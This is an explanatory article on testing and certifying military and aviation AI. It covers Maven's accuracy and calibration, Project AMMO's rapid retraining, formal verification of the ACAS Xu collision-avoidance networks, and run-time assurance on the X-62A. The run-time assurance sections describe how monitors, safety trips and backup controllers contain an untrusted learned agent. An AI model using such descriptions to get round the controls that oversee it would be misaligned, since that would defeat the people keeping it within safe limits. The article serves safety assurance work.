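In 2019–20 an update to a fielded vision model scored worse than the version it was meant to replace. The team repeated the test with more data, got the same result and held the update back, even though users needed it immediately and every earlier update had improved on every measure. It then learned that the vendor had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements, who knew the model less well, had not tested the update enough before delivering it. The developers improved and retrained the model, and it went into use after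 a new test. This is good evidence for testing by someone other than the vendor, but the decline was large enough to show in the overall scores. Those scores might not have revealed a decline confined to one kind of terrain.

### The published accuracy figures

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after Maven's combat trials began, the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

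Katrina Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg article, published a book on Maven in 2026. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was dense green jungle instead of dry, yellowish earth. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

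The figures all indicate that performance depends heavily on surroundings, but they are too vague to compare. The reports don't give the number of images used to calculate each percentage or the rate of false alarms. "Identifies a tank 60% of the time" sounds like recall, and a model that labeled every object a tank would have 100% recall.

The figures are also old, and developers have had years to fix known weaknesses by labelling more images, perhaps 10,000 for a single algorithm. No comparable figure for the models in use in 2026 appears to be public, so the snow result is evidence only of past performance.

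Outsiders can't use Maven's combat record to judge how well it performs, because the number of strikes it aided is classified. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and finds that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that Maven reduced it. Without knowing which strikes involved Maven, outsiders can't tell whether it contributed to the increase.

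Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The detection was correct, and a test of recall would count it as a success regardless of who was in the vehicle.

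### When the confidence score is wrong

A wrong label does less damage if its confidence score is low, because the analyst then has a reason to look again. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force experiment, separate from Maven, in which confidence was high despite frequent errors. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the experimental program did well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

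Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result can't show which change caused the failure. His percentages are spoken estimates, though a gap of 65 points is far too large for rounding to explain.

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Among all the labels with a confidence of *c*, a share *c* should be correct:

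P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

If the Air Force program had produced 1,000 labels at 90% confidence, an analyst who trusted the scores would have expected about 100 errors, but there would have been about 750. Hiding every label scored below 85% would have removed none of these errors.

To measure calibration, testers sort a model's outputs into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each band:

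ECE = Σ (outputs in band ÷ all outputs) × |share correct − average confidence|

With every output in one band, the Air Force program's error would be |0.25 − 0.90|, or 0.65. A calibrated model would score zero.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A program that was right 25% of the time and reported 25% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, and its users would know to check every result. Developers can often improve a model's calibration after training by rescaling its scores. But they fit the rescaling to validation data, so a model well calibrated on oblique views can still be badly overconfident on overhead ones.

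### What an average hides

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in each condition, weighted by each condition's share of the test images. Suppose that a tenth of the images in Bloomberg's comparison showed snow and that Maven got 30% of those right. It would need to get only about 63% of the rest right to average 60% overall. Someone who saw only that average would learn almost nothing about Maven's accuracy on snowy images.

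Averages can hide bad calibration in the same way. A model might report 90% confidence on every image but be right on 96% of summer images and 36% of winter ones. If winter images make up a tenth of the test set, the model is right 90% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. If it is then used where half the images are winter ones, its accuracy falls to 66%, but it still reports 90% confidence.

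The obvious remedy is to publish results separately for each condition, with the number of images tested, but this requires much more data. If a model gets 6 of 20 snow images right, its score is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54% because the sample is so small. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either way can take about 385 independent images for each condition.

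Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery of a weapon but very little from any other angle. Developers of driverless cars can fill such gaps by filming more streets, but armed forces can't arrange to photograph an adversary's missile launchers in the snow. Many researchers therefore generate artificial images from real ones. These help with training, but a good score on images with artificial snow is weak evidence that a system will recognize targets in real snow.

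### Counting the combinations

Before measuring accuracy, testers can check the training data's combinatorial coverage, meaning which combinations of conditions the data contain. For example, with two terrains (desert and forest), two seasons (summer and winter) and two sensors (a daylight camera and an infrared one), there are three pairs of factors. Each pair has four possible combinations of values, so there are 12 combinations to cover.

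Suppose the training images come from three settings: desert in summer by daylight camera, forest in summer by infrared, and desert in winter by infrared. Each setting contributes three pairs of conditions, and no pair repeats, so the data cover 9 of the 12 possible pairs, or 75%.

| Factors | Pairs in the training data | Missing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and season | desert–summer, forest–summer, desert–winter | forest–winter |
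| Terrain and sensor | desert–daylight, forest–infrared, desert–infrared | forest–daylight |
| Season and sensor | summer–daylight, summer–infrared, winter–infrared | winter–daylight |

The data include forest images and winter images but no images of a forest in winter, so a simple checklist would miss the gap. Adding daylight pictures of a winter forest would fill all three gaps, so four of the eight possible settings are enough to cover every pair. The reduction grows quickly with more factors. Ten factors with four values each have more than a million full combinations but only 720 pairs.

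The measure shows where evidence is missing. A commander about to send the model to a northern forest in January can see that the training images don't include those conditions together, and can ask for a test there first. The list of missing pairs is more useful for this than the 75% figure. Testers should run the same check on the test images, because if those came from the same three settings, the model could get a high score without being tested in a winter forest.

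However, coverage can't predict accuracy. The model might cope with a winter forest because it has learned about forests and winters separately, or it might fail in a desert it has seen thousands of times. A combination also counts as covered whether there is one image of it or 10,000. This makes more sense for ordinary software, where a particular pair of inputs will often trigger a fault every time, than for a model that may recognise one snowy tank and miss the next. Even complete coverage of pairs would leave four of the eight full settings untried.

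The list of factors is also a weakness, because testers can include only the factors they think of. The three in this example omit viewing angle, which may have caused the Air Force program to fail. Before the war in Ukraine, few testers would have listed "turret missing" as a condition for tanks.

### Retraining in days: Project AMMO

Once testers find a gap, developers can collect images of the new conditions and retrain the model. This used to take the US Navy months. Its underwater drones search for mines with sonar and cameras, and a model picks out suspicious shapes. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* explains that recognition software built for uniform seabeds does worse in coastal waters, where varied sediment and abundant marine life create clutter. An official of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into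 the armed forces, said the Red Sea floor looks different from the seabed off Hawaii (quoted by Latent AI, one of the vendors).

The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit responded with Project AMMO, short for Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations. Five vendors supplied tools to track, retrain and redeploy the models. At an exercise in autumn 2023, update time fell by 97%, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Domino, the vendor of the main platform, says in *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and the time to deploy to the drones fell from 6 months to 6 days.

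*US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Navy awarded Domino a further contract, worth up to $99.7 million, in April 2026, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. A Domino executive said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. The executive was promoting the company's product, but the 2023 exercise makes the claim plausible for the retraining itself.

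All these figures measure speed. A Defense Innovation Unit official also said the project had halved the time it takes to search the seabed (gCaptain), and a Navy commander said it had improved target detection (Verdict). Neither claim includes the number of mines that the old and new models missed, which matters most to a ship's crew.

Faster retraining clearly helps when the enemy lays a new kind of mine, but it puts more pressure on testers. At six days per update, the Navy could produce about 60 versions a year instead of two. Suppose every version fell just short of the required standard, and the test wrongly passed 5% of them. On average, three bad models would pass every year, compared with one every ten years at the slower rate.

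Each new version also needs testing under old conditions, since retraining for Hormuz can change how the model performs in the Baltic. The National Academies call for evaluation under both the previous and the newly observed conditions. For mission-critical or safety-critical systems, their committee also supports an operational test before any substantive update is used. It suggests that a short test in realistic simulation could be enough, but a simulated seabed contains only the clutter its builders thought to include.

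Good test data may be the hardest part to speed up. Testers can count missed mines only if they know where the mines are, which usually means laying dummies at known positions on a similar seabed. They can't do that in a few days in a contested strait. If they reuse an old test set, developers gradually tune the models to it, so it will become unreliable much faster with 60 updates a year than with two. The AMMO software also lets the Navy monitor models in the field and correct failures, according to Stone, but the Navy may not discover that a model missed a mine until the mine explodes.

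### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That piece cites a New York Times report that a US investigation had found the United States responsible. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, with the language model Claude, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

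Press reports give several causes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, points to ageing target databases and a missed note that the site was a school. Critics blame over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it remains unclear how much each cause contributed.

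If the reports about the databases are right, even a perfect image-recognition model might not have prevented the strike. A model can correctly find a building in a photograph and match it to a record that is years out of date about how the building is used. Withheld images, calibration checks and coverage counts test how the model handles its inputs, but not whether the intelligence is current.

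The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Testers could test this check before a war by building a practice target list that includes sites whose use has changed, then counting how many of those sites the whole process, including its human reviewers, catches at wartime speed.

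## Proving properties of a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

The tests of Epic's alarm and Maven's detectors relied on samples, and a sample with no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. Aviation regulators want stronger evidence for software that could bring down an aircraft. Developers usually provide it by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard for airborne software from the US body RTCA, known in Europe as ED-12C.

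DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and must justify or remove any code that serves none. Testers must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program raises an alert when another aircraft is within two miles and getting closer, three tests are enough. One has both conditions true and should raise the alert, and the other two each have only one condition true and shouldn't. A decision with ten conditions needs about 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

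This tracing doesn't work inside a trained network. A developer can link the requirement "turn away from an aircraft straight ahead" to the network as a whole, but not to any of its thousands of weights. It is also too easy to write tests that exercise every decision. A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A few tests could switch every unit in a small network on and off, but the network's behaviour depends on which units are on together, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from the US engineering society, explains why engineers can't rely on the existing standards for AI.

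### From a table to 45 networks

Much of the research on this problem uses one example, a collision avoidance system for drones called ACAS Xu. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right. The advice comes from a table that scores all five options in 120 million situations. Seven quantities define each situation, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), both speeds and the previous advice.

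Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out cuts it to just over 2 GB, which is still too much for certified avionics, where about 120 MB would be acceptable. They trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores, but it took 50 times as long as the table to give advice. They therefore split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Only one network runs at a time, so the advice comes slightly faster than from the table.

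In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks had about 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. After changes to the training, the networks' rate was 1.451 per 10,000 encounters, nearly the same as the table's 1.472. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7%.

The networks remain a research prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes ACAS Xu as a table-based system and proposes another way to shrink the tables, using diagrams of yes/no choices.

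Simulation can't prove that such networks are safe. Even 1.5 million simulated encounters without a failure would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about two in a million, and a network might still give absurd advice between the simulated points.

### A proof by hand

Formal verification replaces the sample with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. A network with one input *x* and two ReLU units is enough to show the method:

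- first unit: *a* = max(0, *x*)
- second unit: *b* = max(0, −*x*)
- output: *y* = *a* + *b*

The verifier takes a property as input, such as "for every *x* from −1 to 1, *y* is at most 1". It then looks for a counterexample, an *x* from −1 to 1 for which *y* is greater than 1. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it for all the infinitely many inputs in the range.

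The constraints are the three equations and the limits on *x* and *y*. Only the two ReLU units make them hard to solve, because each can be on or off, so the verifier can split the problem into cases. If *x* is zero or more, *b* is 0 and *y* equals *x*, so a counterexample would need an *x* above 1, which is outside the range. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and *y* equals −*x*, so a counterexample would need an *x* below −1, also outside the range. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the property is proved. If the limit on *y* were 0.9, the first case would contain counterexamples, such as *x* = 0.95.

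Splitting on every unit is impractical for large networks, since each one can double the number of cases. Modern verifiers therefore start by calculating bounds. The crudest method treats the units separately. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both units being on at once, which can't happen.

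A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on *x*. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the standard formula. If a unit's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) ÷ (*u* − *l*)

For the two units here, this gives *a* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the *x* and leaves *y* ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting on either unit. When such bounds are too loose, the verifier uses a method called branch and bound, in which it splits on one unit, calculates tighter bounds for both halves, and repeats until it has an answer or runs out of time.

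### The 2017 results

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first to verify networks as large as those of ACAS Xu. The version of ACAS Xu it verified had 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each (Julian and colleagues describe 270). *Reluplex* also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Their program, also called Reluplex, delays splitting for as long as it can. It starts with a guess that breaks some constraints and repairs them one at a time. To check whether the small network above can output at least 0.5 for an input between 0 and 1, it starts with every value at zero and raises *y* to 0.5. That forces *a* to 0.5, which forces *x* to 0.5, and all the constraints are then satisfied. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often made it unnecessary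 to split on the rest.

The researchers checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
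| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
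| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Of 171 checks, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and left 5 undecided. The checks that did not time out took about ten days of computing in total.

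The violations of the two properties had different causes. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's advice for that input disagreed with the table. Simulations had already indicated this fault, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 instead led them to change their minds about the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable.

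### How far verifiers have scaled

Verification tools compete each year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 ranked tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The tools had 116 seconds for each problem, including property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, and property 7, which Reluplex never settled. Better algorithms and faster hardware both contributed to the speedup.

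Verifiers also handle much larger networks now. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But these are proofs of local robustness, each showing only that limited changes to the pixels of one particular picture can't change its label.

Factors other than size also make verification difficult. The contest included 200 robustness problems on two small vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models but have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The winning tool proved 123 of them. On three traffic-sign classifiers, it found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the rest. Memory is also a limit. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of a single very wide layer can fill 4 GB before the verifier has calculated any bounds.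 They spread the weights over two graphics processors and got identical bounds with 34–39% less peak memory.

Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one such result. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Two researchers built it in two months, with the AI system Claude Code writing the program.

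The contest can miss false proofs because, on most problems, it counts a proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the α,β-CROWN team, which set these problems, had left out most pictures with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool could have got the same score. The contest's organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

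### What the ACAS Xu proofs leave open

A proof covers only the inputs its property specifies. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone, with both aircraft near top speed. Multiplying these ranges gives about one part in 40 million of the situations the network accepts. These situations are very dangerous, so the proof is worth having, but even ten properties this narrow would leave most situations unchecked. Of the ten, only Property 7, whose proof attempt timed out in 2017, covers the network's full input range.

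The network is also only part of the system that gives the advice. In Julian and colleagues' design, other software adjusts the network's scores before choosing an option. Because position data are uncertain, the system also evaluates several possible positions and averages the scores. As a result, the system can violate a property that was proved for the network. Suppose higher scores are better and there are two equally likely positions. At one, "left" scores 10, "clear of conflict" 9 and "right" 0. At the other, the scores for "left" and "right" are swapped. "Clear of conflict" isn't the best option at either position, just as property 3 requires, but the system would choose it because it averages 9 and the other two average 5. To rule this out, the verifier would need a property about the averaged scores.

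Rounding creates another gap, because most proofs treat numbers as exact but computers round them. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. Starting from 16,777,216, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The same network can produce slightly different scores on two processors that add numbers in different orders, and its advice may change where two options have nearly equal scores.

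Verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Reluplex checked its accumulated error regularly and rebuilt its equations when the error passed one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Earlier verification contests allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the limits exactly to overturn another tool's proof. The organisers run the counterexample on one fixed version of the software, which makes the result repeatable but doesn't show what an aircraft's processor would do.

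One remedy is to prove a property with a margin large enough to cover rounding errors. If rounding can shift each score by at most 0.001, the best option will stay ahead as long as the proof shows that it leads by more than 0.002. Someone still has to establish the 0.001 bound for the actual hardware.

The hardest extension is from proving properties of one decision to proving them for a whole encounter. Each turn changes the positions of the aircraft, and each piece of advice determines which of the 45 networks runs next. A left turn followed by a right turn might cancel out, even if each was sensible when advised. A verifier can follow the whole range of possible positions forward, but its bounds get looser at every step and the number of possible paths grows. With five options each second, there could be almost 10 million sequences of advice after ten seconds.

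An alternative is to find a set of safe situations and prove that each one leads only to situations in the set, so the proof covers encounters of any length. The 2026 contest had 12 problems of this kind, from simulated control tasks simpler than air traffic. The best tools proved six and found counterexamples to the other six. Such proofs also rely on a model of how the aircraft move, so they don't cover a drone that turns later than the model predicts.

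Still, proofs have one advantage over tests for systems that developers keep retraining. Developers can use a counterexample to retrain a network and then check the same property again without weakening the result, whereas reusing a test set this way does weaken it. Every new set of weights needs new proofs, but the contest allows at most six hours in total for all 186 ACAS Xu problems.

### Learning assurance

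ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, so an engineer can write "an intruder straight ahead" as a range of numbers. The table also provides a reference answer for every situation on its grid. A network that detects other aircraft in camera images has neither advantage, because nobody can define "every image that contains an aircraft" as a range of pixel values. Regulators therefore also need evidence about how developers trained such a network.

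The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. The approach keeps conventional methods for the ordinary software around the model and adds steps for the data and the training. Developers first define the operating conditions, with a range for each factor that matters, such as altitude, light or the speed of other aircraft. They must then show that the data are accurate, traceable to their source, and complete and representative for those conditions. To look for gaps in the data, they can use the combinatorial coverage counts described for Project Maven.

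Developers must keep the training, validation and test data separate. After training, they show that the model performs well enough on new data and that small changes to its inputs don't cause large changes in its output. Formal verification can help with the latter. Finally, they check that the model still behaves correctly on the aircraft's hardware, where rounding may differ.

In effect, learning assurance traces requirements to data instead of lines of code. This link is weaker because a complete and accurate dataset can still produce a faulty model. Developers may therefore also add run-time assurance, a simpler mechanism that overrides the model near a safety limit.

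These requirements are not yet final. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency published a general framework in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them as a team, so it would not cover a drone that avoids collisions with no person involved.

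Industry is writing a more detailed standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324. The two bodies formed a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration that August, gave a target publication date of June 2026. It is unclear whether the committee met that date. EUROCAE also planned supporting documents for June 2027, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

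## Flight-testing the X-62A with software retrained between flights

In December 2022, years before EUROCAE planned that analysis, the US Air Force let neural networks trained by reinforcement learning control an F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers updated the networks between flights, sometimes within hours, and had no formal proofs like those for ACAS Xu. The crew's safety therefore depended on equipment and procedures that would keep the jet within limits even if a network gave bad commands.

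The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force's Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Prince explains in *The AI Test Force* that it can imitate the handling of other aircraft, from a large transport to a Cessna. The learned component, called an agent, receives data about its own jet and its opponent and works the stick, rudder and throttle as a pilot would. The F-16 is hard to keep stable by hand, so the agent's inputs always pass through the jet's conventional, well-tested flight control software, which moves the control surfaces.

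### The 2022–23 campaign

Two programmes shared the aircraft. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, used dogfighting, or combat close enough for the pilots to see each other, as its test problem. The other programme practised longer-range combat against a simulated opponent. Together they made 12 flights from 1 to 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Engineers could swap one team's agent for the other's in minutes. The longer-range team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

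Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. The campaign ended in September 2023 with dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 flights before the dogfights, so the exact total is uncertain. A line count is an odd measure for a learned system, because retraining can alter every parameter without changing any code. The number of different agents flown would be more informative, but the official accounts don't give it.

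Normally, a team that changes flight-critical software runs regression tests and has the new version cleared before it flies. After retraining, however, the team can't tell which tests are relevant. Kohler writes that aviation historically prohibited machine learning because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A team dealt with this by relying on a protective system that stayed the same while the agents changed. An official on the longer-range programme credited that system with letting updated agents fly without airworthiness problems. In effect, the team cleared the limits around the agents and treated them as untrusted software.

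Agents could be turned around within hours only if they were already installed and working. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, by the test pilot Gregory Search (2025), describes months of planning among dozens of organisations. One team took six months to train and fly a new type of network, which was fast for the programme.

### What protected the crew

The agents learned from billions of simulated engagements that rewarded good manoeuvres. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so training did not discourage turns that would break the aircraft. The team added structural limits before the live flights. Agents also had to pass tests on simulated hardware and then on real hardware connected to a simulated aircraft.

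In flight, the X-62A confined each experiment to a smaller range of conditions than an F-16 can handle. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe the "safety trips" that enforce these limits. If an experiment crosses a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller and restores normal F-16 handling. Because the limits are tighter than the aircraft's own, a human safety pilot has room to recover. The safety pilot can also disconnect the agent at any time.

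Testers increased the difficulty in stages, a practice called build-up. The agents first fought simulated opponents. Against the crewed F-16 they began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. An officer quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, a safety pilot would have had just over a second before the jets met to notice a fault, judge it and react, so the pilot could not be the only protection.

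The safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights. That reflects well on the agents, but it is weak evidence about the protection because the dogfights barely tested it. Testers have to push against the limits to find out whether they hold.

### How run-time assurance works

The X-62A's safety trips are a simple form of run-time assurance, which has three parts:

1. **A monitor** reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude many times a second. In some designs it also reads the command the agent is about to send.
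2. **A switching rule** decides whether the aircraft can still stay safe if the agent keeps control a little longer.
3. **A backup controller** takes over if the answer is no. It is a conventional program that performs one simple manoeuvre, so engineers can analyse it fully.

F-16s have long carried a system of this kind to keep pilots from flying into the ground. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. Latched designs keep control longer, until the aircraft meets a stated condition.

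Most of the difficulty is in the switching rule, because an aircraft can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. Suppose a jet is 2,000 feet above its permitted floor and diving at 700 feet per second. If it can accelerate upwards at 3 g, or about 97 feet per second squared, it needs 700² ÷ (2 × 97), or about 2,500 feet, to level out. The jet would drop below the floor even if the monitor acted immediately, and would drop much further if the monitor waited until the jet reached the floor.

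A control barrier function deals with this by limiting how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary. Let *h* be the height above the floor, so the aircraft is safe as long as *h* is zero or more. The barrier condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the height changes and α is a rate constant that the engineers choose. With *h* at 2,000 feet and α at 0.1 per second, the right-hand side is −200, so the jet may descend at no more than 200 feet per second. At 500 feet above the floor the limit is 50 feet per second, and at the floor it is zero. A jet that always descended as fast as the rule allowed would be about 740 feet above the floor after 10 seconds and 100 feet above it after 30. It would keep getting closer without ever crossing.

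Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that changes the agent's command only as much as such conditions require. At 2,000 feet, the filter would leave a commanded descent of 150 feet per second unchanged but reduce one of 300 to 200. The calculation doesn't involve the agent's parameters, so it is equally valid after retraining.

However, the guarantee holds only if the aircraft is physically able to follow the limit. To follow it down from 2,000 feet, the jet has to slow its descent by α²*h*, which is 20 feet per second squared, or about 0.6 g, and a fighter can do that easily. If the engineers had set α at 0.5 per second to give the agent more freedom, the rule would have allowed a descent of 1,000 feet per second, and following it would have taken more than 15 g. Neither the airframe nor the crew could withstand that, so the guarantee would be worthless. Practical designs therefore have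 to include the aircraft's speed and turning ability in the definition of a safe state.

### Pilots against the Guardrails

In September 2024 the Test Pilot School tested Guardrails, a system of this family, on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points, or planned trials, over five flights. Human pilots took the place of the AI and tried to breach the limits.

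Guardrails doesn't solve the inequality above. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, began at that moment. The smallest safety margin along the predicted path, *m*, then determines how much control the pilot keeps:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*m*)

The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. If β were 0.001 per foot, a predicted margin of 3,000 feet would leave the pilot 95% of the control, and a margin of 500 feet would leave 39%. At zero margin, the backup would have full control. Control shifts gradually, so the pilot can fly along a limit without the system suddenly taking over.

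In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the jet stayed between them. In another test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a geofence, a virtual boundary of the permitted airspace, and Guardrails held the jet parallel to it. In the longest trial, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits at once.

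Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points, but the measured load on the jet went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. Guardrails kept its commands within those limits, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way than its model of them. A tighter limit on the commands would have allowed for the error. The jet also bobbed up and down near the floor as the pilot and the backup worked against each other, and it lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails didn't control speed, and an aircraft that gets too slow can't hold a level turn.

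The mathematical guarantee covers a simplified jet, modeled as a single point that flies exactly where its nose is aimed in still air. The tests suggest that this model was accurate enough for altitude and position but slightly wrong for load. The sample is small, and by the formula for a test run with no failures, 14 passes support only a failure rate below about 19%, assuming random conditions. Passes against hostile pilots are stronger evidence than passes under random conditions, but nobody can calculate by how much.

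The proof allows for any command, so in theory it makes no difference whether a pilot or an agent sends it. But an agent might change its commands faster than a pilot can, and these flights did not test that. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS tested "enhanced safety rules" for autonomous vehicles on the X-62A in April 2026, but gives no results.

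### From simulation to flight

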